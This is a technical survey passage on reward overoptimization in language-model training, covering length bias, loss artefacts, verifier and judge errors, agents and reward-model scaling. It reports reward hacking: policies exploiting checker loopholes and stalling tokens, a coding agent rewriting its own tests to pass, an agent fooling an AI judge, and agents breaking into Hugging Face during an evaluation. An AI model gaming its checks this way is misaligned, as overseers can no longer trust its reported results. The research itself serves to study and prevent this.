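Chat models usually become more verbose during RLHF, largely because their reward models score longer responses too highly. In reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, the extra length may instead come from useful reasoning or from how the training loss averages over tokens.

Length is the best-measured direction of drift because counting tokens requires neither density ratios nor human judges. Wang and colleagues also describe exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking.

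### How a slight preference becomes a large increase

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that the answers people prefer are only slightly longer on average than the ones they reject. In a Reddit dataset, preferred summaries average 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2. In a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, the averages are 79.6 and 75.7. Yet when they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on these data with DPO, its answers were about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range of lengths in the data.

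The solution of the standard RLHF objective shows how this can happen. Suppose the lengths of the reference policy's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and the reward model adds *b* points per token, regardless of content. Reweighting by e^{r/β} then raises the average length by

$$\Delta = \frac{b\,s^2}{\beta}$$

Suppose a reward model scores responses 0.1 higher for each standard deviation of extra length. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response one standard deviation longer has only a 52.5% chance of winning a comparison. But at β = 0.05, the optimal policy's average response is two standard deviations longer than the reference policy's. Only 1 in 44 reference responses is that long. The policy can therefore produce responses so long that extra words no longer help, as in the example of extremal failure from Gao and colleagues.

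Reward models can also exaggerate the data's preference for longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied three datasets: human comparisons from WebGPT, technical answers ranked by upvotes (Stack), and dialogues with machine-generated preferences (RLCD). Always choosing the longer answer would match the labels only 56% to 63% of the time. But among responses to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72.

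To find out why, the researchers tracked the reward models' confidence on each training comparison. It stayed near zero on most of them. Where the models were confident, they usually scored the longer answer higher, even when the shorter one was labelled as better. A small set of easy examples in which length predicts the label may therefore have had a disproportionate effect on training.

### How much of the reward gain came from length?

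Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies with PPO on all three tasks. They grouped the responses into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each band. A rise within a band must come almost entirely from something other than length.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length of } y}{L} - 1\right|$$

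This reward is highest at a target length *L*, which the researchers set above the starting policy's average. A panel of prompted OpenAI models judged how often each policy's answers beat those of the starting policy.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
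| Win rate, learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of 8 samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because the lengths before and after training hardly overlapped, so there were few responses to compare. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%. On Stack, the starting policy's answers were already close to the length limit, so there was less room to raise the reward by lengthening them.

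The length formula did about as well as the learned reward models. The AI judges may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because choosing the longest of eight samples did worse than training on the formula, even though it gave longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD. Training on the formula without a KL penalty also did worse on those two tasks. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to lengthen its answers with more description. If so, training for length can really improve answers somewhat, as long as the policy stays close enough to the reference policy.

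### What length corrections leave unfixed

The simplest correction for length subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO against a recent reward model. Their strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170 and left accuracy on multiple-choice questions unchanged. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty affected neither TriviaQA accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues note that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words.

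Other attempts to limit length have had mixed results. When Singhal and colleagues tried a length penalty, training failed on two of their three tasks. On the third, the answers were shorter but won only 44% of comparisons with those from ordinary PPO. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO against a reward model doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescales rewards by length kept them at 1,178 tokens, while the model's score on an AI-judged benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Most of the extra length was therefore unnecessary for a high score from that judge.

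For DPO, Park and colleagues derived a correction by adding a cost of α per token to the RLHF objective. With *w*₊ and *w*₋ again as the density ratios of the preferred and rejected answers, and |*y*₊| and |*y*₋| as their lengths in tokens, the loss becomes

$$-\ln \sigma\big(\beta \ln w_+ - \beta \ln w_- + \alpha\,(|y_+| - |y_-|)\big)$$

If the preferred answer is longer, the last term already accounts for part of the preference, so training changes the policy less. Corrected runs with a low β produced answers about as long as those from ordinary runs with a high β, but won more often, by nearly 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. The corrected policies were also further from the reference policy in KL divergence. The correlation between length and KL was weak overall, so a policy can move far from the reference without its answers getting much longer.

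Rafailov and colleagues then tested whether this correction prevents overoptimization, and found that the corrected policy's win rate still rose and then fell as KL increased. After controlling for length, the corrected policy won more often than the ordinary one, but at small KL divergences its raw win rate was lower. They concluded that the correction changes the trade-off between KL and win rate but doesn't remove overoptimization, and might make overoptimization worse.

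In the same experiments, length alone best predicted the log density ratio of a policy's responses for the smallest models and for policies close to the reference policy. This could explain why correcting for length didn't prevent the later decline, since other features may matter more farther from the reference policy.

Another approach is to remove length from the reward model itself. *ODIN* (2024) trains a reward model with two outputs whose sum predicts preferences. An extra loss pushes the first output to correlate with length and the second not to, and the policy trains only on the second. At equal length, the resulting policies scored higher than those trained with length penalties or other adjustments to the training algorithm. But this method removes the correlation only on existing preference data, so it can reappear in the policy's new responses. If longer answers are more informative,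 removing the correlation also removes some valid information.

Lamparth and colleagues found a related problem in a published method that adjusts scores after training. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled responses to all prompts. But best-of-n chooses between responses to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four most recent reward models now gave higher scores to shorter answers. On GSM8K math problems, all five gave higher scores to longer answers, and with one of them the accuracy of best-of-n fell by 3.6 points.

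Reward models can also be biased toward shorter responses. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models could tell correct GSM8K solutions from incorrect ones. A DeBERTa-based model succeeded 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was verbose, but only 49.5% of the time when it was concise. Four newer reward models did better with concise solutions, and one of them dropped from 81.2% to 56.2% when the correct solution was verbose. A length penalty would make that bias worse. Removing a direction for length from that model's internal representation raised its accuracy on verbose correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%. The same change lowered the DeBERTa model's accuracy on them from 83.7% to 46.6%, so it had apparently relied on little except length.

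Finally, developers can correct the evaluation for length by using a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that this correction raised AlpacaEval's agreement with rankings based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. But the correction doesn't change the reward used in training or measure other features, such as overconfidence.

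### Length bias in the loss

Reasoning models trained with checkable answers also tend to write more as training continues, although no learned reward model is involved. Some of this may be useful, because writing out more steps lets a model break a problem into parts and check its work. But Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that the GRPO loss can also cause it. Leaving out clipping, GRPO maximizes

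$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{A_i}{n_i}\sum_{t}\rho_{i,t}, \qquad A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Here *G* is the number of responses to a prompt, *n*ᵢ is the number of tokens in response *i*, and ρ is the per-token probability ratio from PPO. Dividing by *n*ᵢ gives each token in a long response less influence. Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1. Each token gets a penalty of 0.002 in a 500-token answer, but only 0.0005 in a 2,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, while among correct answers it favours the short ones.

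Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO, divides every response's loss by the same constant and drops the division by the standard deviation. They compared it with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under both methods, responses grew longer as the reward rose, but with GRPO they kept growing after the reward gains slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made incorrect answers much shorter, while reaching similar accuracy. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the correction makes the gradient noisier.

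The size of the bias is less clear. *R²PO* (2026) compared an early GRPO model with a later one on 100 GSM8K questions. Incorrect answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones stayed at 212. The increase fits the predicted pattern but is small. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as minor in GRPO, where correct and incorrect answers roughly balance. In GSPO, a variant that uses one probability ratio for the whole response, correct answers dominate the updates, and the same division makes responses shorter.

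*What Broke & Why* (2026) instead attributes length bias to averaging over all tokens. It recommends averaging within each response first, which is the rule that Liu and colleagues criticize. The mathematics supports Liu and colleagues. The log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the gradient of the expected reward gives every token in a response the same advantage, regardless of the response's length. A long response therefore has more total influence, which is part of the correct gradient.

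The loss can also amplify a length penalty. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes this problem when a small discount for length is combined with GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If two correct answers receive 0.99 and 0.98 because one is longer, their advantages become 1 and −1, the same as for one correct and one incorrect answer. Training then reinforces saving a few tokens as strongly as solving the problem. The paper avoids this by removing the division.

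DPO may have a length bias of its own. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the DPO loss is sensitive to length, and reports that a correction shortened outputs by 10% to 40% while improving performance.

### A test for the three causes

Changing one part of the process at a time can distinguish longer responses caused by reward-model error from those caused by useful computation or an artefact of the loss. The table shows what to expect if there is only one cause.

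| Test | Reward-model error | Useful computation | Artefact of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad or condense answers without changing their content, then score them again | Scores change | Scores stay the same | Scores stay the same |
| Shorten the reasoning on the same questions, then check the answers | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds |
| Retrain with the same reward but equal weight for every token | Growth continues | Growth continues | Growth mostly disappears |

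More than one cause can contribute, so the tests may link part of the growth to each. Padding cannot change the score when a program checks only the final answer, so that setup rules out reward-model error as the table defines it. The padding test still matters when a learned reward model scores the reasoning steps. Wang and colleagues report that reasoning models can learn to add filler, which the researchers call "stalling tokens".

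The second test requires shortening the reasoning, because simply comparing long and short answers can be misleading. Answers to hard questions tend to be longer and more often wrong, so length can look harmful even when it helps. For chat answers with no checkable result, people would have to judge whether the longer version is better.

Some of the length growth in the older chat results may also have come from the training code. Liu and colleagues found that five open-source PPO implementations divided the loss by response length, although the PPO formula doesn't. One was TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues had used. But on Stack, Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on data balanced so that longer answers weren't preferred more often than shorter ones. With this reward model, PPO shortened the average answer from 203 tokens to 148, and the policy won 57% of comparisons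 with ordinary PPO. The original reward model was evidently a major cause of the growth on that task. Balancing worked less well elsewhere. On WebGPT it reduced the reward model's accuracy almost to chance, and on RLCD the correlation between reward and length hardly changed.

Changing the reward can also make a reasoning model's responses grow instead of shrink. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses shrank almost to nothing under ordinary GRPO. With an added reward for reasoning steps and no length penalty, they grew until training became unstable.

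Developers should run the tests separately on easy and hard questions, because the same extra reasoning could be useful on a hard question and wasted on an easy one. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that responses grew longer even on questions the model always answered correctly, which contribute nothing to the GRPO update because all their advantages are zero. The paper attributes this to training on hard questions, which makes words such as "wait" more common everywhere and so triggers further reasoning whether or not the question needs it.

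*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) builds a similar distinction into training. For each question, it uses the sampled responses to estimate whether longer reasoning improves accuracy, then rewards length, penalizes it or does neither. This needs no extra sampling, but the long and short responses to a question may differ in more than length, so the estimate is weaker evidence of length's effect than directly shortening the reasoning would provide.

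## Does the argument hold for tests, AI judges and agents?

The argument also applies to tests and AI judges, because they score some responses wrongly and a policy can learn to produce those responses. But distance is a poorer warning sign here than for a learned reward model. Many of the errors are close to the reference policy, and an agent can end up in situations nobody checked while hardly changing how it acts.

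### What validation covers

| Evaluator | What people can check in advance | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | Whether the program recognizes equivalent forms of the right answer | It rejects an unexpected format, or the answer key is wrong |
| Unit tests | Whether the tests accept a known correct program and reject known wrong ones | A wrong program passes because no test covers its mistake |
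| Formal proof checker | Whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem | A valid proof of the wrong statement passes |
| AI judge with a rubric | Whether its verdicts match people's on a sample of responses | It misjudges new kinds of response, or the rubric omits something important |

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors. Programs that check mathematical answers are right at least 99% of the time when they accept an answer, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones. AI judges more often err by accepting wrong answers. In one study of competition problems, an AI judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Both patterns have exceptions, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that the more common error depends on what the evaluator checks and who built it.

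### Why many recipes drop the KL penalty

Liu and colleagues, who developed Dr. GRPO, argue that a rule-based checker removes the worry about leaving the region where the reward is accurate, so they set β to zero. In the notation used earlier, this would mean the error *e(y)* is zero for every response, so the average error is zero whatever the density ratios are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, also gives the absence of reward-model error as the main advantage of checkable rewards, but makes an exception for incorrect solutions that pass the check.

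Other recipes drop the KL penalty for different reasons. *DAPO* argues that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point anyway. That bears on whether the penalty gets in the way, but it doesn't show that the checker is right about the outputs the model produces once it has moved. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics questions, dropped the penalty because the two GPUs used for training could not hold both the reference model and the policy. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes removing the penalty as common practice and reports that doing so did not cause overoptimization or unstable training.

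Training can work without a KL penalty. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) used plain PPO and rule-based rewards with no KL term, and did better than a DeepSeek model built on the same base, with a tenth of the training steps. Comparing whole training recipes doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, but *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, describes a more direct test in which the Skywork-OR1 developers added a KL term. The policy soon became almost identical to the reference policy, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition stopped improving. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), also on mathematics, a stronger penalty delayed the collapse of training but substantially lowered accuracy.

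The case for dropping the penalty may also depend on having many new problems to train on. Pu and colleagues argue that recipes without the penalty succeed because they train on each problem about once, whereas their own agent, which trained repeatedly on the same tasks, did worse without it.

Distance can also cause harm unrelated to the checker. In *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on chat without a KL penalty greatly improved chat performance, but the model became much worse at mathematics. Shenfeld and colleagues found little forgetting after training with pass-or-fail rewards, so how much a model forgets seems to vary with the task and the reward.

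### Correct only for the solutions its authors foresaw

The reply to Liu and colleagues is that an exact rule can still be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics checker that always accepts an answer off by one when the correct answer is 10,000 or more, presumably because its tolerance for rounding grows with the number.

The DAPO developers evidently did not assume that their checker was accurate. They had a language model rewrite their training questions so that every answer was an integer. For example, if the original answer had the form (*a* + √*b*)/*c*, the new question asked for *a* + *b* + *c*. A program can easily read integers, so this kept training within the range of answers that the checker handles well.

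Code is harder to check. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software issues in which a model writes a patch and unit tests check whether it works. In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined. It had chosen these problems because models often failed them, so the figure doesn't describe the whole benchmark. But the 138 problems make up 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of all problems in it have flawed tests.

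OpenAI's audit found tests that reject correct patches. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) looked for the opposite error by having an automated attacker search for patches that pass the tests but behave differently from the correct patch. According to Gupta and Joshi, the attacker found a patch known to be wrong on 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. When language models wrote additional tests to block the wrong patches, 61.9% of the new tests rejected the correct patch.

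An attacker who searches for loopholes may find ones that ordinary training never reaches. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a policy trained on simple programming problems with incomplete tests. Errors in the tests raised its training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed, and the share of reward going to wrong programs did not grow over 800 steps. A different rule-based checker fared worse. It was meant to reward policies for working out a general rule from examples, but it tested only whether they labelled the examples correctly. Policies learned to list the labels without finding a rule, and from about step 250 the reward rose without a matching rise in true performance.

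### Which errors does training exploit?

Suppose a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ₊ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ₋, whatever else the response contains. If *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = \rho_{+} + J\,r, \qquad J = 1 - \rho_{+} - \rho_{-}$$

With ρ₊ = 0.1 and ρ₋ = 0.3, wrong answers receive an average reward of 0.1 and correct ones 0.7. Correct answers still receive more, so the best policy is the same as with a perfect checker, but learning is slower because the gap is 0.6 instead of 1. Every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted and every correct one is equally likely to be rejected, so the policy can't increase its reward by finding wrong answers that pass more often. Moving further from the reference policy therefore adds no risk.

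Experimental results are roughly consistent with this. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% accuracy on mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when the rewards had no errors. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

Random errors do more harm when training uses a KL penalty. Multiplying the reward by *J* while leaving β unchanged gives the same optimal policy as keeping the true reward and raising β to β/*J*. In the example, a β of 0.05 acts like 0.083. The policy then stops closer to the reference policy than the developer intended, and longer training doesn't correct this.

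Errors that depend on the response are more dangerous, because a policy can learn to trigger them. In an experiment with arithmetic problems, researchers altered a checker to accept wrong answers containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the correct checker. The damage from such triggers depended on how often the starting policy produced them and how much extra reward they earned. An error that earned reward only half the time did no such damage.

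The starting frequency matters because a policy learns only from responses it samples. In a run with 25,600 samples, a trigger that the reference policy produces once in 1,000 responses would appear about 26 times even if the policy never changed. A trigger that it produces once in a million responses would have a 2.5% chance of appearing. The errors that training finds first are therefore often the ones nearest to the reference policy.

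This weakens the protection that a KL penalty provides. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical paper on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, shows that a limit on KL keeps exploitation rare only if it was already rare under the reference policy. At 0.6 nats, the one-in-10,000 flaw in the earlier table can reach 10% of the output, while a loophole that the reference policy uses 5% of the time can reach about 42%. At 3 nats, that loophole can make up all of the output.

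However, errors this close to the reference policy are relatively easy to find before training. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which 16 samples per task were enough to predict where incomplete tests would reward wrong programs. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of these errors.

Some failures appear only after the policy has changed. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a small language model to check mathematical answers, and it did well on a fixed test set. During reinforcement learning, they sampled 1,000 questions at each checkpoint and compared the small model's scores with GPT-4o's. The scores diverged after about 450 iterations, when the policy had learned to submit single symbols and gibberish that the small model accepted. A rule-based checker continued to agree closely with GPT-4o. The original argument therefore holds almost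 unchanged for the fine-tuned model, which was accurate on the responses people had checked and failed on the ones that optimization produced.

### A judge that stayed calibrated for 100 steps

A judge is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to answers match how often those answers are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers it assigns a probability of 0.8 should be correct. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tested whether a judge can stay calibrated while a policy trains against it.

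Their judge has about 26 billion parameters and estimates the probability that a final answer is correct, without seeing the answer key. They calibrated it on 1,024 answers from four other models, froze it, and then used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems for 100 steps, with 256 answers per step. They did not use the answer key in this training, but they used it afterwards to check the judge's scores on all 25,600 answers.

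The judge's probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by about 7 percentage points on average. A comparison judge that was built on the same language model but gave its verdict in the ordinary way was off by 14 points. The calibrated judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy did not learn to inflate it.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy on 500 test problems |
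|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Comparison judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

This evidence is unusually direct because Agnihotri and Kapoor checked their judge on responses the policy produced, while most studies validate a judge on a fixed set of responses. But the experiment is small, with one run per reward, one small policy and one subject. The judge also comes from the researchers' own company, and the training included a small KL penalty (β = 0.001).

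A run of 100 steps could also easily end before a failure begins. In another study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases, and policies discovered six of them after 68 to 478 steps. The fine-tuned checker in *From Accuracy to Robustness* looked sound for about 450 iterations, though steps in different experiments aren't equivalent.

The judge's calibration got worse when the questions changed. In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy for 50 steps only on problems that it mostly failed at the start. The judge gave the policy's answers an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% were correct. The policy still improved, to 74.1%, and showed no sign of exploiting the judge. The overconfidence came from the harder mix of prompts, which a KL penalty on responses does not measure. The judge was also less reliable on code. Only 74% of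 the programs it gave a probability above 0.9 were correct, perhaps because a judge that reads code without running it can miss rare bugs.

### Why distance is harder to define for agents

An agent alternates between its own actions and replies from its environment, such as the output of a program or the text of a web page. Let *a*ₜ be its action at step *t* and *h*ₜ everything that came before. The density ratio of the whole sequence is

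$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

The KL divergence between two agent policies is still well defined, but it counts only the agent's choices, because the probabilities of the environment's replies are the same under both policies and cancel out. Suppose developers check an evaluator on a coding agent that works with a closed set of files, then give the agent internet access. If the agent still follows the reference policy, its KL divergence from that policy is zero, even though it now reads pages and takes actions on which nobody checked the evaluator.

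An agent can also reach a new situation through its own choices. One unusual action adds to the KL divergence only once, and the environment's response adds nothing. If the reference policy would almost never meet that situation, staying close to it means imitating behaviour that nobody has examined either. Occupancy measures would include the change in situations, but they are hard to estimate, and small changes in behaviour can accumulate over a long task. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and nobody had checked an evaluator on that behaviour.

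Most evaluators for agents also check only the result. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that unit tests can show that a patch works but not how the agent produced it. The agent may have found the published fix instead of solving the problem. Before training, developers can remove leaked answers from the environment but not every shortcut, because some depend on where the agent looks for information.

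Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of evaluator errors in agents, so most of the evidence comes from audits. In one audit of 13 leading models, the share of attempts that exploited the grading program ranged from 0% to 22.3%. Strengthening the graders cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. However, *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in changing environments, briefly reports a case from training. The agent learned to fill its actions with complicated text that led an AI judge to approve them wrongly. Adding a style check stopped this.

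If the agent can modify its own tests, the evaluator can change along with the policy. In a coding experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a small model first tried to modify its tests, failed, and went back to solving problems. Later attempts succeeded, and by the end it exploited the evaluator 99.9% of the time and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Validating such an evaluator on examples beforehand doesn't help much, because the agent can replace the program that people validated.

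People may also have to decide what counts as success. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours for the same behaviour, depending only on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

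## Does a better reward model enlarge the trusted region or move the failures?

In experiments with a synthetic ground truth, larger reward models and larger datasets let a policy move further before its true quality falls. This suggests they enlarge the region where developers can trust the scores. But the results are mostly averages, which can improve while new and rarer failures appear at the greater distance. The outcome also depends on whether developers keep the old distance or use the better reward model to optimize harder.

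### What each position predicts

The case for enlargement is that a reward model's errors are ordinary failures to generalize. More parameters and more varied data reduce such errors in other neural networks, including on inputs somewhat outside the training data. If the same is true of reward models, an optimizer has fewer errors to exploit at every distance from the validation distribution.

A better reward model may only move the failures, because optimization pushes the policy towards the responses that the reward model overrates most. Once the worst error is corrected, the policy moves towards the next worst. No dataset can cover every possible response, and a policy that moves further from the validated distribution reaches errors nobody has seen.

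| | Same distance as before | New, greater distance at which true quality peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Enlargement | Fewer failures of every kind | Higher true quality, with failures no more common or severe than at the old peak |
| Relocation | The repaired failures become rare, but others partly replace them | Failures at least as common or severe as at the old peak, and of kinds that earlier checks missed |

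Both positions allow average quality to improve at the old distance, so a higher average there cannot decide between them.

### Larger reward models

When Gao and colleagues enlarged the reward model while keeping the policy and the training comparisons the same, β, the coefficient of the harmful term in their formulas, fell smoothly. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every reward model size, so the whole improvement came from the fall in β, which they interpret as a gain in robustness.

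The table uses their formula for reinforcement learning to show the effect of reducing β by 10%, starting from the invented coefficients in the earlier example, where α was 0.6 and β was 0.2. The last column is β*d* ln *d*, the amount by which the gold reward falls short of the straight line α*d*.

| Reward model and distance | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward | Reward lost to the β term |
|---|---|---|---|
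| Original, at its peak | 55 | 1.48 | 2.96 |
| Improved, at the same distance | 55 | 1.77 | 2.66 |
| Improved, at its own peak | 106 | 1.86 | 4.33 |

Optimizing only as far as the old peak gives nearly four fifths of the improvement. Continuing to the new peak adds a little more true reward, but the loss is then almost 50% larger than it was at the old peak. The loss grows regardless of the invented numbers, because at the peak it equals (α − β)*d*, and both factors increase as β falls. It also grows under the best-of-n formula, where the loss at the peak always equals the gold reward there, which rises as β falls.

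The formulas therefore partly support both positions. True reward is higher at the new peak, as the enlargement view predicts, but the policy also loses more to the reward model's errors. Because the figures are averages, they don't show whether many responses are slightly worse or a few are terrible.

With a 12-million-parameter reward model, additional comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, although the coefficients showed no clean trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not change it.

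Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust, regardless of their size and amount of training data. If this were generally true, developers could predict robustness from held-out loss before training a policy. Later studies give some reason to doubt it, since they found only a weak link between benchmark scores and PPO results. Coste and colleagues point out that developers cannot always choose a larger reward model, because reward models usually start from language models that require extensive pretraining.

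### How much distance more data supports

Aouad and colleagues derive a relationship between the amount of preference data and the distance it can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability *p*. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K* nats, no policy can gain more than

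$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part with *K* is the familiar square-root bound. The other part comes from counting. *M* comparisons include at most 2*M* different responses, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to a new prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the average. A policy can at most use the data to pick the highest of about 2*pM* Gaussian draws, whose expected maximum grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

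The table shows the bound for *p* = 0.01, an invented value.

| Comparisons | KL at which the data become the limit (nats) | Largest possible gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 6,000 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| 60,000 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| 600,000 | 9.4 | 4.3 |

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow in proportion to log(*pM*). If the rule is right, more data enlarges the trusted region, but very slowly. Ten times as much data supports about 2.3 more nats, and 10 more nats would require about 22,000 times as much.

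They tested the predicted growth in the gold-model experiments described earlier. For each of the three proxy sizes, they trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and fitted several curves to ten peak gold rewards. For the smallest proxy with clean labels and best-of-n sampling, √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation, log *M* explained 99.0%, √*M* explained 80.3% and *M* explained 57.1%.

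The evidence is strong for slow growth but weaker for the exact formula. With the two larger proxies and clean labels, √(log *M*) fitted significantly better than log *M*. With the smallest proxy the two were statistically indistinguishable, and log *M* fitted slightly better when random noise had changed about a third of the labels. The fits also concern the height of the peak, so they don't directly test the rule for how many nats to allow.

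The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may have come from the wider range of prompts, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of having more comparisons.

The theorem also implies that true reward levels off, rather than falls, when the budget is too large. Its ideal proxy gives each response the true reward one should expect given the data, so a policy's average proxy reward equals its average true reward, and a larger budget can never make the optimized policy worse. True reward levels off because the proxy scores unlabelled responses as average, so optimization doesn't push the policy towards them. Aouad and colleagues warn that a budget growing faster than log(*pM*) risks overoptimization, but this is their interpretation. Overoptimization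 would require the proxy to overrate responses that the data never covered, which the ideal proxy doesn't do but a trained neural network may well do.

Additional comparisons also have to cover the right responses. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) show in *Iterative Data Smoothing* that if the mix of comparisons stays the same, the usual training method converges to the true rewards as the dataset grows. But a response that appears in only one comparison can still get an extreme score, as in the earlier example, and such responses may keep appearing as a language dataset grows.

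One remedy updates the labels as well as the reward model, gradually replacing each recorded choice with the probability that the reward model predicts. Pairs with many comparisons still get accurate scores, while a pair seen once has little influence. This makes the reward model less likely to overrate a rare response because of one lucky comparison. But it adds no information about whether the rare response is good, so the uncovered region becomes less dangerous but remains outside the validated region.

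### Fresh labels in rounds

A developer can also collect new labels on the outputs the policy now produces. The earlier calculation by Gao and colleagues predicts that splitting a total distance *d* into *k* rounds of labeling adds β*d* ln *k* to the gold reward, if the coefficients stay the same across rounds and the rounds' distances sum to *d*.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained a new proxy reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, and optimized a policy against it with PPO.

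The gap between proxy and gold rewards narrowed each round, but only slightly after the third. In the first round, the gold reward became negative beyond a KL of about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL, as long as each round restarted from the original fine-tuned policy. A little overoptimization remained with every method tested.

They compared three ways of using the preference data, restarting the policy each time:

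- Training only on the latest round's comparisons moves the validated region to where the policy has recently been. It clearly beat the first round with the same number of comparisons, so the source of the labels matters as well as their number.
- Sampling from all rounds, with the total held constant, did slightly better than using only the latest data.
- Combining all the data did best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. This comes closest to enlarging the region, but by the fourth round it also used four times as many comparisons.

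Sampling had only a small advantage over using the latest data, which suggests that much of the benefit of combining everything came from the larger dataset. The first round may also have been easy to beat, because it used 1,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues' reward models needed more than that to do much better than chance.

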